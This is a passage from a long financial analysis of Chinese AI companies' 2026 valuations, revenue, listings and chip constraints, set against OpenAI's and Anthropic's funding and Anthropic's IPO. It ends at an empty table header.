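K3 explains less of the July valuation than the press suggested. 李 had reported the pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion on 30 June, more than two weeks before K3's release, and it didn't change. Excitement about K3 probably helped Moonshot raise $3.5 billion instead of $1 billion to $2 billion, which lifted the post-money valuation. K3 affected the pre-money valuation in the next round, when Moonshot asked for $50 billion.

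Moonshot also charged much more for K3 than for its predecessor, K2.6. A million output tokens cost $15, up from $4, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5. Daily sales still reportedly rose sixfold. On 19 July Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power.

According to Sacra, newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had overtaken K3's July benchmark results by the autumn. Investors who closed the $50 billion round in October therefore knew that K3 was no longer clearly ahead. They were presumably paying for its customers and for Moonshot's next models.

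### Annualised revenue of $1 billion

Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March, $200 million in April, $300 million in mid-June and $1 billion in August. Bloomberg's sources said in September that Moonshot had recently given investors the $1 billion figure (杨, 2026, *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*). The figure therefore comes from the company, but it became public through unnamed people while Moonshot was raising money.

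Statements from named executives were much vaguer. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on 18 July that annualised revenue from businesses had grown severalfold since K3's release the day before. KrASIA noted that she gave no amount or measurement period. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the business side, said in June that API revenue and the number of paying users abroad had each grown 400%, but Li's report of the speech doesn't specify over what period. The $200 million figure for April has somewhat better support, because Fortune attributed it to a statement from Moonshot's financial adviser.

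The jump to $1 billion in annualised revenue is still plausible. It means monthly sales rose from about $25 million in June to $83 million in August. If the reported sixfold increase in daily sales had lasted, annualised revenue would have reached about $1.8 billion, so $1 billion is what one would expect after the initial rush faded.

Higher prices could account for most of the growth. In June the API brought in a little over 70% of revenue. If every API customer had moved from K2.6 to K3 and used the same number of tokens, API revenue would have risen to about 3.75 times its June level, assuming input prices rose as much as output prices. Total annualised revenue would then have been about $880 million, even with no growth in subscriptions. Some customers surely stayed with cheaper models, so new customers must have joined or others must have used more tokens.

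The API's large share also makes the term "annual recurring revenue" misleading for Moonshot, because API customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time, rather than paying a regular amount as subscribers do. Yang warned in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO* that developers' short-term experiments and promotional credits can inflate such figures. The article also described Moonshot as unprofitable because of its computing costs.

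These numbers are hard to check. For example, TechNode's sources said in February that K2.5 had earned more in 20 days than Moonshot had in all of 2025. At an annualised $100 million, 20 days of sales come to only about $5.5 million. Either Moonshot had earned very little in 2025, or the sources were counting something else, such as the full price of a year's subscription on the day the customer paid.

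If the leaked figures are roughly right, the valuation followed revenue closely until the summer:

| Valuation | Annualised revenue at about the same time | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (February) | $100 million (early March) | 100 |
| $20 billion (May) | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| $31.5 billion pre-money (June) | $300 million (June) | 105 |
| $50 billion (October) | $1 billion (August) | 50 |

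Up to June, investors paid about 100 times annualised revenue in each round, so faster sales explain nearly all of the rise in valuation. The multiple halved in the last round, possibly because Moonshot had named its $50 billion price in July, before anyone knew the August sales. Investors may also have doubted that the surge in sales would last. If annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by December, as Moonshot expected, the multiple would be about 25.

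Moonshot may also earn money from companies that run K3 on their own computers. K3's licence requires any business that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. This was a negotiating position, and Sacra reports signed agreements only with smaller platforms.

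### The planned Hong Kong listing

By late March, less than three months after Yang said there was no hurry to list, Moonshot was discussing an IPO with CICC and Goldman Sachs. Zhipu and MiniMax were then each worth roughly $40 billion in Hong Kong, four times Moonshot's February valuation. In July Moonshot asked its shareholders to approve a listing, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

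Moonshot filed its application confidentially around the start of September. It declined to comment, but three people told Reuters about the filing, separately from LatePost's report, and one of them said the company wanted to raise $3 billion. A day later, *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) put the sum at up to $5 billion, and Bloomberg's sources gave the same figure in October. If Moonshot sold $5 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the buyers would own about 9% of the company.

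Before listing, Moonshot had to change its legal structure. Its investors owned shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which controlled the business in China through contracts instead of direct ownership. Many Chinese startups use this arrangement, called a variable interest entity (VIE), to raise foreign money in industries that restrict foreign owners. In May, Moonshot told shareholders that it would dismantle the structure after Beijing made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

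On 29 July the Chinese operating company became a joint-stock company, the form it needs to issue shares to the public. Two of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had to complete the move to China before filing. But according to Sacra, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was still closing the Cayman holding company and transferring investors' stakes to the Chinese one. In mid-November, *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (Seyfferth, 2026) also described the change as a step before the listing. Moonshot had probably done enough of the restructuring by September to apply, and left the transfer of stakes for later.

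The change could delay when investors can sell. As a mainland company, Moonshot would fall under the same one-year rule as Zhipu. If Moonshot lists in the first quarter of 2027, investors who bought at the $50 billion valuation could not sell on the stock market until early 2028. The free float would be small at first, so Moonshot's share price could be as volatile as Zhipu's.

Moonshot still needs approval from the Hong Kong exchange and from China's securities regulator, which treats a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, as Gordon explains. Hong Kong has special listing rules for technology companies that spend heavily on research, so Moonshot's losses do not in themselves prevent it from listing. The larger risk may be the data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek that Chinese government agencies have reportedly opened. Kitson reported in October that these could change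 the timetable and the sum raised.

In September Anthropic accused Moonshot of unauthorized distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Information reported in October that answers from OpenAI's Astra had been used to help develop Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not responded publicly to either allegation, according to Sacra. If American companies restrict its access to their models, or foreign customers become wary, the sales that support its $50 billion valuation could fall.

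In July a Moonshot listing seemed possible before the end of 2026, but by October the target was the first quarter of 2027. Some investors in the final round considered that quarter a favourable time. However, Zhipu's largest lock-up ends in January, and heavy selling of its shares could lower the price Moonshot can ask.

Moonshot is also considering a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed this in September to the company's need for cash and the number of other companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Leaving the Cayman Islands should help with a Shanghai listing too, because Moonshot would avoid the stricter test that MiniMax faces.

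## Which companies count as AI startups: ByteDance, StepFun and the chip designers

The Wall Street Journal called DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup, but that ranking depends on which companies count as AI startups. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is unlisted, builds its own AI models and is worth several times as much as DeepSeek. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, reached a market capitalisation of 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) two weeks after the Journal's report.

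DeepSeek ranks first only among unlisted companies whose main business is AI models. ByteDance leads by a wide margin if companies with other main businesses are included. If listed companies are included, the ranking also depends on whether chip and robot makers count as AI companies. If they do, Cambricon competes with Zhipu for first place.

The label "startup" isn't enough to decide which companies count as AI startups. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon…* (2026) used the word six years after Cambricon went public in 2020. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) says ByteDance became "the world's most valuable startup" through its video apps.

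### Two rankings from one publisher

The Hurun Research Institute in Shanghai published two rankings in 2026 that treat these companies very differently. The first, in January, covered China's 50 most valuable AI companies, listed or not. Companies qualified only if their core business was AI computing power or algorithms, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026). Hurun valued listed companies at their closing prices on 9 January. For unlisted companies, it used their latest funding round or the prices of similar listed companies, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026).

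Chip companies took seven of the top ten places in Hurun's ranking, with Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX in the first three. Hurun left out ByteDance because AI is not its main business, and DeepSeek because it concentrates on basic research. It also left out robot makers such as UBTECH.

In January DeepSeek was barely a business, with revenue of only about $7 million in 2025, and Hurun had no funding round to go by. That makes Hurun's decision to leave it out for doing research seem less odd, even though developers around the world use its models.

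A company had to be worth 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) to make the list and 73 billion yuan to make the top ten, DIGITIMES reported. DeepSeek would have just missed the top ten at the $10 billion valuation (about 68 billion yuan) it first proposed to investors in April. Its June valuation was nearly five times the top-ten threshold.

Hurun's second ranking, the Global Unicorn Index, came out on 25 June. It covers unlisted companies in any industry that were founded after 2000 and are worth more than $1 billion. *China's ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10* (Dou, 2026) reported that ByteDance came third in the world and first among Chinese companies, at 3.3 trillion yuan ($485 billion). The financial technology company Ant Group was sixth at 592 billion yuan, the online fashion retailer Shein ninth at 456 billion, and DeepSeek twelfth at 340 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax were ineligible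 because they had gone public.

The index does not independently confirm DeepSeek's valuation. Its cut-off date was 1 January, according to Newsgd's *China home to 381 unicorn firms* (2026), and DeepSeek had no outside investors then. Hurun evidently updated the company's value later, as the Hurun Research Institute (2025) did for large changes up to the release date of the previous edition. Hurun's figure for DeepSeek, 340 billion yuan, is exactly $50 billion at the exchange rate behind its other figures, so it probably converted the press reports' "more than $50 billion" into yuan.

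| Ranking (2026) | Listed companies | Main business | Highest Chinese company | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurun China AI Top 50, January | included | AI computing power or algorithms | Cambricon | left out |
| Hurun Global Unicorn Index, June | left out | any | ByteDance | 12th worldwide |
| Wall Street Journal, June | left out, by implication | AI, by implication | DeepSeek | first in China |

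### ByteDance

ByteDance's latest valuation, about $400 billion, comes from a share buyback. In November 2026 it offered to buy up to 25 million shares, or about 1.5% of the company, from investors at $241.35 each, for a total of up to $6 billion. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported the plan, based on a letter to shareholders.

The price was 20% higher than a year earlier. In August 2025, Reuters' sources said ByteDance would offer employees $200.41 a share, valuing the company at more than $330 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025). That was more than six times DeepSeek's valuation in its June round. In November 2026, ByteDance was worth more than four times DeepSeek's second-round valuation.

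Hurun's June estimate of $485 billion was well above the price ByteDance offered in its buyback five months later. ByteDance sets the buyback price and, as the buyer, has a reason not to set it too high. Hurun may have come closer to what outside investors would pay, or it may have overestimated. Either figure is far above DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation.

Rankings of AI startups usually leave ByteDance out because its main business is TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. ByteDance's valuation mostly reflects what investors think of those apps, so it is a poor measure of what its AI models are worth. But the apps are hard to separate from AI, because ByteDance grew by using AI algorithms to choose the videos each person sees. Hurun's rule makes sense only if it refers to companies that sell AI itself.

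ByteDance also competes directly with DeepSeek. Its Doubao chatbot is China's most popular, and in March 2026 it had more monthly users than Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited in DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). ByteDance is less strong in the underlying technology. Bloomberg reported that its co-founder Zhang Yiming had recently given the AI team the goal of competing with the leading US laboratories within three years.

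A fairer comparison would be between DeepSeek and ByteDance's AI business alone. To match the $90 billion valuation of DeepSeek's second round, that business would have to account for about 22.5% of ByteDance's $400 billion. ByteDance may soon have to value the business, because it plans to offer its AI staff 300 million shares that track its value. ByteDance wants to recruit and keep researchers, which was also DeepSeek's first reason for selling shares.

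ByteDance as a whole may not have a stock-market price for years. It must go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes by a set deadline, which it has proposed postponing by four years, to December 2030.

### Chip designers and robot makers

On 30 June, Cambricon became the first company on Shanghai's STAR Market to be worth 1 trillion yuan. It appears to have closed above that value, although Yicai wrote that it reached it "briefly". 中金在线's *科创板首支万亿市值大票诞生！寒武纪年初至今累计上涨75%，历史新高* (2026) reported during trading that the company had passed 1 trillion yuan at 1,593 yuan a share, and the shares closed at 1,595.55 yuan.

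A later report makes it possible to calculate the closing value. On 27 November, 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上*, gave a market capitalisation of 687.3 billion yuan at 1,093.91 yuan a share, which means that Cambricon had about 628.3 million shares. If it had the same number in June, its value at the close was:

1,595.55 yuan × 628.3 million shares = 1,002 billion yuan, or about $148 billion.

That was nearly three times DeepSeek's valuation in its June round. It was also more than Zhipu's $138 billion at the close on 22 June, though Zhipu had briefly been worth about $170 billion earlier that day.

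Cambricon's shares then fell 39%, to 968 yuan on 26 October, despite strong results. Third-quarter revenue doubled from a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, and net profit rose to 1.40 billion, both quarterly records, according to Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Ge's *Chart of the Day* (2026) linked the fall in chip shares to a wider technology sell-off and growing doubts about the returns on AI investment. Such doubts matter to a chip designer even in a record quarter, because its future sales depend on how much its customers spend.

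At 968 yuan a share, Cambricon was worth about 608 billion yuan, almost the same as DeepSeek after its second round (605.5 billion yuan, calculated from the company registry). Cambricon's shares had risen 3.8% that day, so DeepSeek had been ahead on the previous trading day. A month later, Cambricon was clearly ahead at 687 billion yuan ($102 billion), after its shares jumped 16% in one day.

Chip designers and model developers are part of the same boom, but their businesses differ. Cambricon can profit whichever Chinese laboratory builds the best model, as long as the laboratories buy its chips. Its net profit in the third quarter was larger than Zhipu's revenue in the first half of the year.

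US export restrictions also affect the two groups in opposite ways. Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, partly credited the restrictions for the chip companies' success, because they pushed China to develop its own chips. The same restrictions make the best chips scarce and expensive for DeepSeek.

If chip designers count as AI startups, it is hard to say which other chip companies should. CXMT, one of the investors in DeepSeek's second round, makes memory chips, which Gordon notes are used in PCs and smartphones. In late October it was the most valuable company on the mainland stock exchanges, according to a headline listed with 郑's report. AI data centres need memory too, but few people would call CXMT an AI startup.

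Counting robot makers as AI startups changes the top of the ranking less. Hoogewerf said many of the robotics, AI and new energy companies joining the unicorn index had reached valuations of several billion dollars soon after they were founded. But DeepSeek ranked above every other newcomer. Unitree, known for its dancing humanoid robots, has been preparing to list in Shanghai.

### StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI

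StepFun counts as an AI startup under even the narrowest definition, because it is unlisted and develops its own models. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded it in 2023. It is much smaller than DeepSeek or Moonshot but raised a lot of money in 2026.

StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million) in January, more than either Zhipu or MiniMax had just raised by going public (Liu, 2026, *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals*). In February it was planning to raise another 2 billion to 3 billion yuan at a valuation of up to $6 billion (The Standard, *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*). By May the round had grown to nearly $2.5 billion (Lv, 2026, *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*). If the investors kept to the February valuation of $6 billion, and that figure excluded the new money, StepFun was worth about $8.5 billion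 after the round.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun was about to apply for a Hong Kong listing and that its main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). DoNews put the proposed valuation for cornerstone investors at about $10 billion. StepFun had revenue of nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion yuan ($178 million) in 2026. A $12 billion valuation would be about 67 times that expected revenue. The company hoped to raise up to $500 million, according to Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China's next AI IPO contender*.

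StepFun focuses on putting its models into phones and cars. They run on more than 42 million devices, and its partners include the phone makers OPPO, Honor and ZTE. DoNews argued that revenue from these devices is more predictable than API sales, because replacing a model inside a phone or car is harder than switching to a cheaper API. But the investors in StepFun's May round included ZTE and the device manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, which, like some of DeepSeek's investors, may have paid more for the sake of business ties.

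On 4 December, Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) reported that StepFun had suspended its listing plans after the downfall of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary. Infinigence AI, another startup backed by Shanghai's state investors, reportedly did the same. The public market has therefore not tested the $12 billion price that investors proposed for StepFun in June.

StepFun was one of six young companies that the Chinese press called the "AI tigers". The others were Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI. Baichuan and 01.AI have stopped competing in general-purpose models, according to DoNews. Baichuan was still on Hurun's January list, so Hurun valued it at 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) or more. 01.AI probably wasn't on the list. Xinhua named Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun, all founded in 2023, as the list's youngest companies, and would presumably have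 included 01.AI, which was founded the same year. Hurun may have valued 01.AI at less than 9.5 billion yuan, or decided that algorithms were no longer its core business.

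## OpenAI and Anthropic: how large the gap with the US is

OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more money in the eleven weeks before DeepSeek closed its first round than DeepSeek was worth. Both are American AI startups. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. By early December 2026, investors valued both companies at well over $1 trillion.

### The rounds of March and May 2026

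OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a funding round of $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. It was then earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualised.

OpenAI may never receive some of that capital. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, but $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that $35 billion, the round would total $87 billion, and the post-money valuation would be $817 billion at the same share price.

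Anthropic raised less, but at a higher valuation. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion and said its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion that month. The round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised.

Both companies published these figures themselves, whereas DeepSeek's come from leaks, the company registry and its investors' filings. A company raising money has a reason to make its sales look good, but Anthropic's later accounts support its claim. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $11.5 billion in the second quarter, which is equivalent to $46 billion a year.

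PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, calculated that to justify a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is at least seven times its annualised revenue in May. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if its gross margin were below 35%.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's smaller round

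Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June and published one in late September. In early November it added its third-quarter results. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue had risen to $17 billion but growth had slowed. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributed the loss to computing power that Anthropic had rented at short notice.

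A further update on 10 November put annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion. Six weeks earlier, investors had been told to expect a valuation of close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

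Demand then pushed the price above that range. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest IPO on record, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The final total was 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is exactly 15% more shares, the amount banks can usually add to an IPO when demand is strong. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

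Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at $97, fell below $83 within days and passed $121 on 3 December.

Reports from 3 December give very different market values for Anthropic. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion with the shares at $121.50, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put it at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.86. These figures imply about 18.1 billion and 13.2 billion shares respectively. The larger share count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares staff may receive later through options and similar awards. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO was also fully diluted, since 18.1 billion shares at $83 come to that amount.

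Anthropic's market value warrants some of the same caution as Zhipu's. The IPO covered only about 8.5% of Anthropic's shares, and early shareholders are usually still under a lock-up. Between 24 November and 3 December, the share price rose from about $82 to more than $121, adding about $700 billion to the fully diluted value. That increase is nearly eight times DeepSeek's second-round valuation. Some buyers may have been anticipating Anthropic's possible entry into the Nasdaq 100 index on 11 December, which JPMorgan expected to lead funds to buy $12.7 billion of shares.

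OpenAI postponed its IPO and sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026). Investors quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) recalled a target valuation of $1.5 trillion. After AI shares fell, OpenAI accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion and raised a first $11 billion in early November. The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

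In early December OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round, whose target was by then $20 billion. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 but had about $130 billion left, so it was in no immediate danger. It planned to list in 2027.

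### The ratios

The table compares the spring rounds with DeepSeek's June round, which raised $7.4 billion at a $52 billion valuation. It compares the later US valuations with DeepSeek's second round, which raised $15.8 billion at a $90 billion valuation.

| US company and date (2026) | Valuation | Multiple of DeepSeek's valuation | Money raised | Multiple of DeepSeek's round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
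| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | 16.4 | $122 billion | 16.5 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | 18.6 | $65 billion | 8.8 |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion | 13.9 | $15 billion by 12 November | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, IPO and placement | $1.5 trillion | 16.7 | $119.5 billion | 7.6 |
| Anthropic, 4 December | about $2.2 trillion | 24 | – | – |

DeepSeek narrowed its gap with OpenAI a little between the two rounds. It also raised slightly more than OpenAI had collected by mid-November.

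The gap with Anthropic hardly changed until Anthropic's shares rallied after the listing. The multiple of 24 may be too high, because DeepSeek's $90 billion valuation is based on its registered shares, which may leave out staff options. Anthropic's existing shares alone were worth about $1.6 trillion on 4 December, or 18 times DeepSeek's valuation.

The size of the June round makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because its founder supplied two fifths of the money. Outside investors put in about $4.4 billion, and Anthropic raised nearly 15 times that in May.

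### Revenue

The most obvious reason for the gap is that the American companies sell far more. At the end of September, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $71 billion and OpenAI about $50 billion, compared with $1 billion for DeepSeek. In the third quarter, Anthropic brought in as much revenue every nine hours or so as DeepSeek did from January to July.

Anthropic's sales were 71 times DeepSeek's, but its IPO valuation was only 17 times as high, so investors paid about four times as much for each dollar of DeepSeek's sales as for each dollar of Anthropic's. They must have expected DeepSeek to grow much faster, or valued something not yet reflected in its sales, such as its research.

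These revenue figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines subscription income with a projection of customers' usage over a year. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised. Growth during the quarter or an optimistic projection could explain the difference from $50 billion. But no plausible correction would bring OpenAI's sales near DeepSeek's.

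Profitability explains much less of the gap. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. DeepSeek's net loss for January to July was about $106 million. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, and DeepSeek's was 44.6% for the first seven months, according to its leaked accounts. Anthropic and DeepSeek may assign computing costs differently, but DeepSeek's margin does not seem to be lower.

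### Computing budgets

In September, Anthropic had committed to spending $518 billion on computing power over about a decade, and it had to pay most of that whether or not it used the capacity. By November the commitment had grown to $895.4 billion, which averages about $90 billion a year if it also covers ten years. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure from January to July, a rate of $2.8 billion a year.

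The ratio is about 32 to 1, but it compares what Anthropic has committed to spend with what DeepSeek has already spent. Anthropic's spending will probably start well below the average and rise, and the company mostly rents capacity while DeepSeek buys its own chips. Still, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter alone, three times DeepSeek's total for seven months.

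Investors care about computing power because a developer needs it both to train better models and to serve more customers. In its March announcement, OpenAI called it a "strategic advantage" and described a cycle in which more computing leads to better models, more sales and then more computing. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument because it was seeking $122 billion to spend on computing. More computing doesn't always lead to more sales, however. OpenAI had an enormous computing budget in the autumn, but its sales stopped growing when customers were disappointed with GPT-6.2.

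The cycle also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Anthropic can sign such large contracts partly because investors value it so highly. If DeepSeek had been worth $965 billion in June, it could have raised $65 billion by selling under 7% of its shares.

Some of the money also returns to the investors who provided it, as it may at DeepSeek. Amazon and Nvidia promised about two thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion, and both sell it computing power or chips. Several of the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares are also its suppliers. The American valuations may therefore be somewhat high too.

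### US chip controls

DeepSeek's computing budget also buys less than the same sum would in the United States. Servers with Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than five times as much in China as in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all $15.8 billion from its second round on them, it would get about what $3 billion buys elsewhere. Chinese chips are an alternative, but they don't seem to be a full replacement yet, given how much Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia's.

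Chinese developers had partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

Moonshot appears to be heavily exposed. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). Competitors overtook Kimi K3's July benchmark results by the autumn, so a company with one major release a year could spend most of that year behind. But this forecast assumes a total loss of access, and the rule allows for licences.

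DeepSeek may be less exposed because it has been buying its own hardware and recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. How much computing power it rents abroad is not public.

The November rule cannot explain much of the gap in valuations so far. DeepSeek's second round and Moonshot's $50 billion round had both closed by the end of October, so the rule could have affected their prices only if investors expected it. The older controls are a better explanation. They probably limit how many customers DeepSeek can serve and how quickly it can train new models, which would hold back the revenue investors expect. But nobody can observe what DeepSeek would be worth without those controls, and its valuation rose 73% between June and October while they were in force.

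### A smaller pool of investors

OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money from almost anywhere. Anthropic's investors in May included the Singaporean state-owned funds GIC and Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. DeepSeek's known investors are all Chinese, and the United States bars American investors from backing Chinese AI companies.

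A shortage of money does not seem to have held down DeepSeek's valuation, although more bidders would normally raise it. Outside investors put about $20 billion into its two funding rounds and competed for places in both.

Zhipu is a useful comparison because foreign investors can buy its shares in Hong Kong. At its June peak it was worth about $170 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's valuation in May, even with very few shares available to trade. Access to international investors may therefore raise a Chinese AI company's valuation, but not to American levels.

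The terms of DeepSeek's shares probably also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's IPO investors could sell on the first day, while most of DeepSeek's June investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years. These restrictions could account for a discount of perhaps a few tens of per cent, but certainly not for a seventeenfold difference.

### Low prices and free models

DeepSeek charges much less than its American competitors for similar work. Even after the August price rise, a million output tokens from V4-Pro cost $3.96 at peak times, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, 12.6 times as much. If the companies' average prices differed by the same factor, Anthropic would have needed to sell fewer than six times as many tokens to earn 71 times DeepSeek's revenue.

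This calculation overstates the effect of prices, because Fable 5 is one of Anthropic's most expensive models and many Anthropic customers use cheaper ones. But it shows that DeepSeek could be much closer to Anthropic in use than in sales. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Because such figures measure spending, a cheap model can have many users and still account for only a small share.

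Open weights reduce DeepSeek's income further, because other companies can run its models or sell access to them without paying it. This helps the models spread, but much of the benefit goes to those companies. Free models also limit what the American companies can charge, and Amazon added to that pressure in early December with Ergo, its first open model.

DeepSeek's prices are low partly by choice, and it can raise them. It kept its customers when it more than doubled its prices in August, and Zhipu and Moonshot sold more after raising theirs. Investors may have been paying for the chance of further increases. But customers who choose a Chinese model to save money would have less reason to stay if it cost as much as Claude.

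### Whether the gap in ability is as large

A company worth 17 times as much may not have noticeably better models for most tasks. Chinese developers have repeatedly come close to the best American models with far less money. DeepSeek did so with R1 in 2025, followed by Zhipu with GLM-5.2 and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

A valuation measures expected profit, and small differences in model ability can lead to large differences in profit. A business that relies on AI to write its software may pay ten times more for a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, because a programmer's time costs more than the tokens. The company with the best model can earn most of the money even if its rivals are only a few months behind.

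The Chinese results may also depend partly on American spending. Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, has accused it of training on Claude's answers without permission. If that is true, some of Moonshot's low costs reflect research that Anthropic paid for, and Moonshot could find it harder to keep up if American companies block the practice.

Costs are rising for the Chinese companies too. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending from January to July was almost 16 times its 2025 rate, which fits Liang's reported view that matching Anthropic's Mythos would take far more computing power. Zhipu spent more than twice its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026.

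Chinese AI startups still spend far less than their American rivals. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 16 times DeepSeek's yearly rate of infrastructure spending. OpenAI's figure is all its costs minus its revenue, so its total spending is even higher.

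## The rankings compared by date, definition and revenue

Among unlisted companies whose main business is AI models, DeepSeek had the highest valuation in China from June to December 2026. If listed companies are included, Zhipu led in June, the leader at the start of September depends on which DeepSeek price is used, and DeepSeek led by a wide margin in December.

### The order at four dates

In this table, "closed" means the valuation in a completed funding round, "talks" a price under negotiation, and "market" a market capitalisation.

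| | 16 June | 22 June | Early September | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
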